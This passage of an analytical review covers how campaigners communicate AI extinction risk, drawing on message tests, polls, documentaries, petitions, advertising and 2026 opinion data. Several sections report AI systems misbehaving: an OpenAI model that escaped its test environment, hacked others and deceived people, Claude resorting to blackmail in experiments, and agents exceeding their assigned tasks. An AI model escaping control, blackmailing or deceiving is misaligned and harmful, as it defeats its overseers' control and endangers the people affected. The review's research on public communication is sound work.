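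The claim about personal relevance seems more accurate, but it also goes beyond the research cited for it. The psychologists whom Trippenbach and colleagues cite found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, but the World Guardians show that people don't ignore everything else. In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues go further and suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the extinction message. But in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should address it, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they controlled it.

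People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, and some may take "losing control" to mean that employers and technology companies do as they please. But voters in the poll also chose between rival policies, and they preferred compulsory safeguards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The safeguards were described as preventing AI from escaping human control or helping to make bioweapons. Most people can evidently engage with the subject during a survey. Trippenbach and colleagues are trying to explain why so few continue to think about it afterwards.

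### The exception made for *The Day After*

Trippenbach and colleagues believe *The Day After* changed opinion and policy, even though nuclear war is also a threat of mass death. They argue that the film succeeded because nuclear war was not remote from people's experience in 1983. Everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of people in Europe and Asia remembered the bombing of their cities.

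Studies found no measurable change in viewers' opinions on policy, so there may be nothing to explain. The explanation that memories of destroyed cities made people receptive also has problems. Most Americans alive in 1983 had been born after the Second World War, and hardly any had been bombed. If such memories mattered, the atomic scientists should have had their most attentive audience in 1946, but most Americans worried little about the bomb that year. Even if the explanation were right, it would count against the claim about death, because it implies that people will listen to warnings about their own destruction once they can picture it.

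The campaign against nuclear testing would have been a better example, because it drew on parents' fears for their children. But the treaty that followed did not end the arms race.

### From choosing a message to acting on it

Participants in the October test predicted what would make them act, but they were not given an action to take, such as signing a petition. Such predictions can be poor guides to behavior. In the 1965 tetanus experiment, fear strengthened students' intentions to get the injection but did not affect whether they got it.

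Jobs scored highest of the themes, but the focus groups suggest that concern about them may not lead people to support regulation. Participants cared deeply about their work but rarely saw losing it as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A worker who reads that AI threatens her profession may take a course in AI rather than call for regulation. Messages about children scored slightly lower but may be more useful, because parents already expect the law to keep dangerous products away from children.

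Disputes over data centers provide evidence of how people behave. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points out that some American towns have had to move public meetings about data centers outdoors to fit everyone in, while the largest protests about AI safety attract fewer people than a single local dispute. This suggests that people act on what is near them. But people opposing a data center also have a clear way to act, since a local council will vote on a specific building on a known date. Few campaigners against extinction risk can offer their supporters anything comparable, so the difference in turnout may have as much to do with whether people feel they can affect the outcome as with the kind of harm.

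### Whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms

Another objection to talk of extinction is that it draws attention away from people AI is already harming, a fear shared by many researchers who work on bias, misinformation and similar problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Participants in two of the experiments were all American, and those in the other were half American and half British.

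Some participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares the ratings of people who read about extinction with those of the control group.

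| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | Not measured | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

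"Significant" here means still significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested. Only the −0.42 result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Otherwise, people who read about extinction were at least as worried about present harms as people who had read nothing. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post by a writer who takes extinction seriously, welcomed the finding as proof that the charge of distraction was false.

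The same experiments give some support to Trippenbach and colleagues. Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They expected both kinds of harm to have about equally large effects. Similarly, Americans in the 2018 survey seemed to doubt the likelihood of an AI catastrophe more than its severity.

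Campaigners would also want to know whether reading about bias or lost jobs makes people more worried about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about present harms, but their article reports only the effects of the extinction headlines. They also asked participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text does not report the results.

An experiment on individuals also cannot settle the whole dispute, because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* notes, the finding leaves open how institutions choose what to fund and regulate. Research on the finite pool of worry suggests why this matters, since COVID-19 reduced attention to climate change without reducing worry about it. A reader can worry about both extinction and biased software, but newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited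 time.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk (2025)* considers the wider charge that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, and so leaves present harms neglected. It argues that ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear, and that more investment would not necessarily prevent work on present harms. Nobody seems to have measured whether legislators who hear more about extinction do less about discrimination or fraud.

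### People who heard the extinction message in full

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke to about 180 people at Harvard University. After his 13-minute talk, he spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

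The average estimated probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer, 6 a lower one and 54 the same. Those who knew little about the subject moved most, by 12 percentage points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower answer and none a higher one. The share who strongly agreed with the CAIS statement rose from 73% to 85%.

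A message about everyone's death did not put this audience off, but they had chosen to spend an evening hearing it, and anyone inclined to avoid the subject would have stayed at home. Their estimates were very high from the start, whereas the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 did not answer the second, and some of those who did may have felt that the speaker's host wanted higher numbers. The event therefore shows that interested newcomers can become more alarmed within an hour, but not how the wider public would respond.

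In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions, and found that it makes little immediate difference. To check that their method could detect a change, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet with several pages from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Hinton's departure from Google, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on experiments in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail. The participants had not chosen the subject of extinction. The analysis covered 97 people who passed a reading test.

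Hou and colleagues measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors, which show how much better the data fit a change in opinion than no change. The evidence that readers came to see AI's effect on society as worse was overwhelming, with a factor of about 147,000. The factor was 37 for a drop in their confidence that testing can make AI safe. The result for loss of control was inconclusive. The evidence favoured no change, by a factor of 7, in readers' views on whether AI will replace human workers.

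Most of the packet was about loss of control, so the lack of an effect on readers' answers about it is surprising. Hou and colleagues asked different questions on this topic before and after the reading, which makes a change hard to detect. They also changed the questions on safety testing, so part of that drop may come from the new questions. The answers about society's future are easier to trust because the question stayed the same, although Hou and colleagues compared the packet's readers only with their own earlier answers.

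If the drop in confidence about testing is real, it should worry campaigners, many of whom want governments to require safety tests. Readers who conclude that tests don't work have less reason to support requiring them. The extended parallel process model predicts that a warning can backfire when it makes the danger seem greater and the remedy weaker. A packet that also explained what a good test could achieve might avoid this.

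In a smaller pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, one of four short texts about extinction. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. A story about people gradually losing control of AI had the highest scores, but the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance. The study had no control group, and it asked people immediately after reading whether their views had changed, which makes them likely to say yes. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that most readers react defensively to such warnings.

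### Making a catastrophe believable

Newer tests suggest that disbelief is a bigger obstacle than dread. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played recorded messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most effective script began with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children. It then described a recent real incident, followed by future catastrophes, and ended with specific laws.

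The July script quoted warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to justify fear of catastrophe. This fairly often convinced liberals but not conservatives. For August, Engagious replaced the quotations with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

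The report gives no group sizes or scores, and the script changed in other ways too, including a new passage acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction. The comparison therefore can't show how much the incident itself contributed. It does suggest that using a real event to talk about catastrophe may avoid the problem Trippenbach and colleagues identified, because it gives people something to picture. Engagious never tried a script that began with catastrophe, so the advantage of starting with jobs remains an assumption.

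Another finding favours a campaign on everyday harms. In July, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. If this holds for the wider public, a campaign could win support for such laws without first convincing people that AI might kill them.

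### The case for stating the danger plainly

*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that campaigners have spent too long on researchers, officials and internet users who have already made up their minds. Most other people, it says, have never heard the basic facts and think of AI as a chatbot that programmers wrote line by line and fully understand. When they learn that its makers don't know how it works, they tend to react with appropriate concern. The post points out that people readily understood why an asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 mattered. On this account, the public has not rejected the extinction message, because few people have heard it explained.

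Candour also has a practical advantage, because opponents can easily accuse a campaigner who talks about jobs but mainly fears extinction of using jobs as a pretext. Engagious says it plans to use the credibility gained on present harms to introduce catastrophic ones. Listeners might accept this if the campaigner is open about both concerns, but could feel tricked if extinction comes up only after they have signed up. None of the message tests measured trust in the speaker over time.

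Campaigns about jobs can lose trust in other ways. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF accused Blue Rose Research of testing how well a false claim about the scale of job losses moved voters towards the Democrats, though it accepts that people's economic fears are real. If a campaign predicts mass unemployment and it doesn't arrive, people may also doubt its other warnings. And if one party adopts the issue, supporters of the other may turn against it, as happened with climate change. The AI Policy Institute found only a five-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether Congress should address loss of control, and campaigners would be unwise to risk widening it.

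The most serious objection to campaigning on everyday harms is that the resulting laws may not reduce the risk of extinction. Retraining and unemployment pay would help people who lose their jobs, but would not make AI any easier to control. Age limits on chatbots might protect children but leave the most powerful systems untouched. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this danger and advise campaigners to present each harm as a sign that AI needs general regulation. They don't explain how to keep legislators interested once a law has dealt with the original complaint.

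The two aims may even conflict. If governments halted advanced AI development to prevent a catastrophe, investment could collapse and cause a recession. A supporter who joined the campaign to protect her job would then have good reason to oppose the halt its founders wanted most.

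## Advertisements, books, films and protests, 2025 to 2026

From 2025, campaigners used bookshops, cinemas, YouTube and the street to try to reach people who, unlike participants in an experiment, had not agreed to read or watch anything. In most of these campaigns they spoke plainly about extinction, while in a few they led with harm to children. The organisers published plenty of figures on how many people they had reached, but very little on what those people thought months later.

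### A bestseller and two documentaries

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, had studied advanced AI for two decades before it made reaching the public a priority. In 2024 it was trying opinion articles, podcasts and interviews, and admitted that it could hardly tell which worked. Its largest attempt was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published in September 2025. According to a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), the book was meant to rally "enough key decision-makers and regular people" to take AI seriously.

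The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. MIRI (2026) thinks it might never have done so without help from people who already shared its worries, so the listing is a poor guide to how many other people read it. The listing may still have brought in other readers later, since bookshops display bestsellers and journalists interview their authors.

MIRI hoped to repeat this with *The AI Doc*, a documentary by Daniel Roher that opened in American cinemas in late March 2026. MIRI asked supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend, because strong early sales lead more cinemas to show a film and keep it longer. The LessWrong post *The AI Doc is coming out March 26* put the film on a par with the book as a way to alert policymakers and the public. The film later moved to the streaming service Peacock, where people could come across it without buying a ticket.

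Viewers who want to act can visit a page by the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit whose co-founders appear in the film. The page offers a report on the laws and product standards the centre wants, and an invitation to join a group called the Human Movement. Roher told Democracy Now!, in *The AI Doc* (2026), that he was "really scared" and was struggling to "compartmentalize" what he had learned, which is presumably easier for someone who has watched the film only once.

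A second documentary, Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, played at the Tribeca festival in June 2026. In a review, Weitzman (2026) described it as both enlightening and anxiety-provoking. Researchers don't seem to have published audience studies of either film, as they did for *The Day After* and *An Inconvenient Truth*.

### Statements and petitions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, until the public wants it and scientists agree that it can be done safely. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names some of the first signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser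 Susan Rice.

The mixture of names is useful because voters may take their cues from their own side, as with climate change, so a conservative who distrusts Rice may listen to Bannon. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) brought together a similar mix of organisations, including the technology institute of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

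Other campaigns asked the public for signatures. Ekō's petition *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) seeks a million names to present to lawmakers, regulators and technology executives. In autumn 2026 a group of video creators started Team Human, whose statement calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

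Team Human advertises that its creators have more than 300 million subscribers. Viewers are counted once for every channel they follow, and about a quarter of the total comes from the engineer Mark Rober. Several of the channels are popular mainly with children, and subscribers may never watch the video about AI.

The creators gave different reasons for signing. One cited the hacking incident involving Hugging Face in July 2026, another wanted to protect the environment, and a third wanted to fight misinformation. All three support a slowdown, but a legislator cannot tell from their signatures which danger they want her to deal with first.

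### ControlAI's appeals to citizens and lawmakers

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, considers such vagueness a serious weakness. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that people who merely dislike AI will settle for half-measures, because a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages. ControlAI therefore talks only about extinction. It also chooses goals it can measure, such as the number of lawmakers who sign its statement, so that new employees can see whether their work is succeeding.

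ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025. It reports that it worked with video creators on 14 videos, and that people used its tools to send more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. By 2026 it had briefed over 400 lawmakers in four countries, and more than 125 British lawmakers supported its campaign, according to its *Superintelligent AI*.

The messages seem to have produced few of these supporters directly. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers led about 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, but about half of the British lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed in person went on to support it. This comparison may slightly understate the emails' effect, since a lawmaker who has received several about superintelligence may be more willing to accept a meeting.

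ControlAI wants to do much more advertising. Miotti and colleagues expect that an average person must see each of its key messages at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. They think they could show advertisements about 2 billion times on a budget of $50 million a year, which would also pay for lobbying in many countries. That would be enough to show one message ten times to 200 million people, or five messages ten times each to 40 million, if the advertisements reached everyone equally often, which they would not in practice.

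Remembering a message is also a modest result. Miotti and colleagues expect further viewings to make people slightly more likely to raise the subject unprompted or change their vote, but they report no measurements of either. They put the chance of achieving a ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million. A reader quoted in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* noted that, according to a footnote, these probabilities came "mostly by gut feeling". Another replied that people in this community often use such guesses to express how confident they are. This is reasonable in conversation, but a donor cannot use the guesses to compare campaigns.

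### Marches and hunger strikes

Protests remained small. PauseAI organised one around the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and another in Amsterdam that December, where it urged the Dutch company ASML to stop supplying firms trying to build superintelligence. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet followed with hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. They wanted the companies to stop racing to build more powerful AI, but the companies did not stop.

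A hunger strike can show journalists and employees that someone takes a danger seriously, but it gives passers-by nothing to do, and few people will join one. MIRI has planned a protest that is easier to join. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the book's website, invites people to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence. MIRI says the march will take place only if 100,000 people pledge to attend.

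This condition helps because one person's effort seems useless unless others join in. Someone who pledges knows she won't end up marching with only forty people. But if the total stays far below 100,000, there will be no march, and the low total will look like a sign that few people care.

In *Memo*, Grace (2026) proposes a group called Firebell that would need no such threshold. Members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency, then "make noise" by talking to relatives, writing to politicians or even ringing bells across a city at eight every evening. The nightly bell is one of the few proposals designed mainly to keep a danger in people's minds, but neighbours would need to know what it meant and might soon stop noticing it.

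### "Do Not Accept"

In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign aimed at people who would probably never read its book. It worked with Don't Panic, a London agency that has made films for charities such as Save the Children, Shelter and Greenpeace. rcc (2026) reports in *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that MIRI planned to show its film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York.

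The campaign imitates the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading. Its film warns that superintelligence threatens everything we love, and the website, *Do not accept*, lists five terms that AI companies have supposedly signed visitors up for. The terms are that AI is already escaping its makers' control, that the makers don't understand how it works, that they keep breaking their safety commitments, that AI will very likely kill everyone, and that nobody can stop because someone else might build it first. The line "You don't have to accept this" follows each term.

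Visitors can open each term to read the evidence. The evidence for the first begins with the July hacking incident, and for the third with Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop a promise to pause development it couldn't make safe. The evidence for the fourth begins with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which supports it only in part. The signatories agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but many would not call extinction very likely. For the fifth term, the site has a second film about whether people could still prevent extinction, with sources on Cold War arms control treaties.

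At the end, the site asks visitors for a name, an email address and a town so that they can tell AI companies they do not accept. In terms of the extended parallel process model, self-efficacy is high because anyone can fill in a form, but response efficacy is much weaker because companies have little reason to give way to a list of names. ControlAI's tools, by contrast, send messages to politicians, who need votes. Displaying a count of signatories may help a little by showing worried visitors that they are not alone.

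To understand the film on its own, a viewer must already know what superintelligence is, that companies are trying to build it, and why it might kill people. rcc complained that neither the film nor the site defines "superintelligence", and that some viewers may confuse it with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. The film also evokes feelings about extinction, which nearly everyone already considers bad, but doesn't connect extinction to AI. rcc compared it to an advertisement claiming that scientists are trying to kill you, and doubted that many people would visit a website to learn more.

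Two readers defended the campaign. Caleb Biddulph thought that plenty of people distrust AI companies and know from films like *The Terminator* how a machine might turn on its makers. He added that AI safety groups already offer many intellectual arguments, while a lot of people respond better to an emotional appeal followed by the arguments. rcc agreed about emotion but not about *The Terminator*, saying that most people get their idea of AI from bad helpdesk chatbots. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none. He reasoned that people advertise what they care about, so an absence of advertisements suggests that few care, and that a simple reminder means something to people who have already heard of the problem.

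rcc and Herd are partly talking about different audiences. In The Argument's poll, nearly all the voters who thought extinction likely ranked other issues higher. They don't need an explanation, and a reminder might raise the subject's salience for them. The film offers much less to someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot. Engagious found that a real incident made catastrophe more plausible to its listeners, and the website has one, but a cinema audience will see it only by looking up the site. MIRI could add fifteen seconds about the incident to half of its screenings, chosen at random, and compare how many people respond.

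*Communications in hard mode*, by one of MIRI's writers, describes a long-running debate among MIRI staff about how to use emotion, which can damage an organisation's scientific respectability. The new campaign is at least open about what its sponsor fears. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter to readers of an AI newsletter, objects to groups that survey the public for whatever message will turn people against AI, but expresses respect for those who sincerely warn of extinction.

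### What a dollar buys

The most detailed public estimate of what such publicity costs is Abramovitch's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, which calculated how many minutes of viewing each YouTube channel got per dollar. He multiplied a channel's views by the length of its videos and by the share of each video that people watched, which he assumed was 33% where he had no data from the creator. He included the value of the creator's time in the costs and subtracted any income from advertising and sponsors.

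He then multiplied the minutes by his own scores for how influential the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message, and how closely the message matched what he wanted people to hear. Someone who wants viewers to change careers might give a video about pausing AI half marks on the last score. The table compares his results with other ways to buy attention.

| Use of the money | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Adjusted for quality |
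|---|---|---|
| Promoting an existing YouTube video | About 8 | No |
| A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement | About 8 | No |
| The same, counting each American viewer as three | About 24 | Yes |
| Paying people the average world wage to watch | 10 | No |
| Rob Miles's videos | About 32 | No |
| Good AI safety channels | 150 to 300 | Yes |

In the last row, the channels appear roughly twenty to forty times as efficient as an ordinary advertisement, but much of that advantage comes from the scores. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a score of 12 because several people said Miles's videos had led them to careers in AI safety. Without any scores, Abramovitch's rough estimates of 31.6 million minutes and $1 million give Miles about 32 minutes per dollar, four times as many as a Super Bowl advertisement. The Super Bowl figure leaves out production costs.

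The data also had errors. One creator replied that Abramovitch had understated his viewing figures tenfold and overstated his costs, and that correcting both raised his result from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. For one podcast, Abramovitch had apparently counted the whole channel's 17 million views instead of the podcast's 1 million or so. The creator added that people watch much less than a third of a long podcast, and that some channels had paid for part of their audience. The ranking is therefore unreliable, but Mox used a similar figure, 120 minutes per dollar, in *The Creator Fellowship* to justify a paid programme for twenty new creators.

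The same creator argued in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that minutes watched are the wrong measure for videos meant to make people act. A little-known channel, Siliconversations, devoted a whole video to asking viewers to email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one per 40 views. A polished video that ControlAI made with the channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but apparently led to many fewer emails.

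A clear request evidently matters, although Siliconversations' viewers may also have been more committed already. Emails do not change policy by themselves. If these worked as well as those from ControlAI's British subscribers, 2,000 of them would persuade one or two lawmakers.

Advertisers' own measures are even easier to misread. AIGSI × AISGF, a campaign that advertises on Reddit, reports costs as low as ten cents per click and says that its users moved, on average, nearly halfway towards "completely changed my mind". These users had chosen to click and then to answer the question, and they judged for themselves, immediately, how far their minds had changed.

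### Publicity from AI companies

Campaigners compete for attention with a much richer industry. Winters (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cited a report that advertisers had spent $1.3 billion on digital advertisements promoting AI. Most of these advertisements presumably sell products, but people who see AI presented every day as a handy assistant may find it harder to imagine it as a threat.

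In July 2026 Anthropic showed a commercial about the risks of AI during a World Cup quarter-final. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) compared it to a public service announcement. The commercial opens with a burning house. A voice asks whether people can trust AI, over what looks like surveillance footage of a crowd. Another asks who will "hit the brakes if we need to", and the picture cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The commercial then turns hopeful, with the slogan "There's hope in hard questions". Anthropic's announcement said it was the company's job to address those questions.

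Viewers mocked the commercial online. One widely shared post made fun of it for showing 300 gravestones for half a second to raise the question of stopping a dangerous superintelligence, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. Others asked whether anyone could trust Anthropic. The objection has some force, because Anthropic used the commercial to ask who would stop a technology that it is building. Some critics, such as Marx (2026) in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, suspect that all such warnings are marketing.

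The commercial raised the idea that AI could kill people, and it probably reached a larger audience in one evening than most campaigners' films have. It also told viewers that experts were dealing with the problem, which may have calmed them, as confidence in computer repairs apparently calmed people before the Year 2000 deadline. No published study seems to have tested this.

Meta ran a 60-second commercial that month with the message that the "future is for everyone". In *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly*, Wilkins (2026) thought both companies were too late to win people back. He cited a Pew survey in which 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. That survey came before the commercials, so it shows how much negative opinion the companies had to overcome but can't show that the commercials failed.

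Both sides also pay people who look independent. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) that the Future of Life Institute had spent $8 million in key states on advertisements in which a mother tells of her child's suicide to argue for regulation. According to the same article, Build American AI, which opposes strict rules, offered creators $5,000 for an optimistic post. The physicist and video creator Sabine Hossenfelder said that a lobbying group had offered her money to read a prewritten script warning that AI would destroy humanity, and that she had refused.

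Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers had probably received money to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Few of the posts disclosed any payment. Undisclosed payment is a particular risk for campaigners, because a viewer who learns that someone paid for one sincere-looking warning has reason to doubt the unpaid ones.

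### How to test whether a campaign raises salience

Views, signatures and sales count only people who responded to a campaign, many of whom already cared about AI. They are also running totals, so they cannot fall. A petition with 500,000 names in March will still have them in September, even if most signatories have not thought about AI since. In a comment on Abramovitch's work, Lucia objected that it measured consumption instead of change, and suggested tracing each step from money spent to a reduction in risk.

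MIRI has argued against having to justify everything it tries exhaustively, because it wants to be free to try many unusual things that each have a small chance of working. This is a good defence of publishing a book, since a book's effects are hard to test in a controlled experiment. Advertising is easier to test, because campaigners can buy it in one region and not in another.

A group that can afford to show a film in thirty American media markets, the areas that share local television stations, could pick sixty, pair them by size and voting record, and toss a coin to decide which market in each pair gets the film. The others could get it a year later. Few groups can afford to advertise everywhere at once, so choosing the first places by lot would add almost no expense.

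A polling firm would survey all sixty markets before the campaign, a week after it ended and six months later. Its interviewers would start with the most-important-problem question, before any mention of AI, and write down each answer in full, so that researchers could separate fear of extinction from fear of losing a job. They would then ask about concern and, last, whether people had seen the film. Researchers should compare everyone surveyed in the two sets of markets. Comparing people who remember the film with people who don't would mislead, because those already interested in AI are more likely to remember it.

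National news, such as a hacking scandal in the middle of the campaign, would affect both sets of markets about equally and so would not distort the result. But if people shared the film online, viewers in the comparison markets might see it too, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

Interviews would be the main expense. If 1% of people named AI beforehand, a study would need about 2,300 people in each set of markets to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. If 5% already named it, detecting a rise to 6% would take about 8,100. Because people in the same market resemble one another, the true numbers would be somewhat higher, and adding markets would help more than adding interviews within them.

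Researchers could also count actions, as Jacobsen did with carbon offsets. ControlAI could report how many emails came from each market, and "Do Not Accept" already asks signatories for their town. If the film's markets were ahead in the first week but not six months later, the group would know that the reminder was temporary and roughly how often it would have to pay for another.

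## The surge of alarm in 2026 and the American midterm election

In the second half of 2026, much of the most alarming news about AI came from the companies building it and their former employees. Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November, which let pollsters check whether worry about AI had affected people's votes. By then most Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only about 3% named data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems, as the most important issue. Voters still rejected data centers almost everywhere they could vote on them directly.

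### From the July disclosures to the September warnings

In July, developers disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their assigned tasks, most notoriously in the hacking incident involving Hugging Face. Most participants in Engagious's August tests had not heard of it, so it seems to have reached little of the public at first, even though it looked like a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem.

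People inside the industry were paying closer attention. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the American government. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total later passed 1,200.

News reports differed on what the signatories wanted. According to Stan, they asked for tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC11, reported that they urged the government to slow development so safety measures could catch up. Someone who read only the CNN story could easily think all the signatories wanted an immediate slowdown.

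Drawing on a Bloomberg report, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 also described a mechanism for use when necessary in *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026). According to the article, the signatories wanted the United States to lead an international effort to set the pace of research on more advanced systems. They warned that AI might develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Google replied that it was committed to developing AI safely, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment.

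In September former Anthropic researchers issued their own warnings, and Dario Amodei, who runs the company, called for AI development to slow down. These warnings reached people outside the industry. In *Parents confront a new fear*, Shammas (2026) describes how Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three in Washington, was walking home after taking her children to school when she saw posts in which AI insiders said the technology could cause human extinction. She stopped in the street. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she told CNN.

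Kinder had been a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and had founded an organisation concerned with AI's effects on jobs, so she already knew a great deal about how AI might disrupt society. The threat of extinction affected her differently because she thought at once of her children, although Trippenbach and colleagues had argued that people struggle to relate extinction to their own lives. Her work makes her an unusual parent, and reporters can find frightened parents if they look for them, so we need polls to learn how common her reaction was.

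### What changed in public opinion

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults interviewed from 24 to 27 September were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. In April 2023 YouGov had found 46% concerned that AI would end the human race. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, since someone can believe that AI could threaten human survival without expecting it to end the human race.

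Surveys can show a change only if similar samples are asked the same question at different times. The table lists four such series, and the last two come from earlier work by Rutgers University and the Existential Risk Observatory.

| Series | What respondents said | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | About the same, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
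| Gallup | Technology could make their own job obsolete, and this worries them | 20%, 2025 | 27%, 2026 |
| Rutgers | They are angry about AI | 19%, late 2024 | 30%, August 2026 |
| Existential Risk Observatory | AI is one of three likely causes of human extinction | 24%, December 2025 | 34%, 2026 |

The Gallup figures cover only workers and come from Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026). Concern about AI's impact on the environment also grew over the year, according to a poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago described in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

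These rises are weak evidence of how people reacted to the September warnings. Gallup published its figures on 15 September and compared them with the previous year's, so much of the increase could have come before even the July disclosures. The Rutgers series ends in August. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) provides better evidence of a quick reaction, from a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September.

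Quinnipiac also interviewed people after the warnings had begun, and its result hardly changed. But it asked how AI would affect people's day-to-day lives, while the former Anthropic researchers were warning about a much larger danger. People could become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse. The result suggests that the alarm did not turn people against AI in general, but it cannot show whether they became more afraid of losing control of it.

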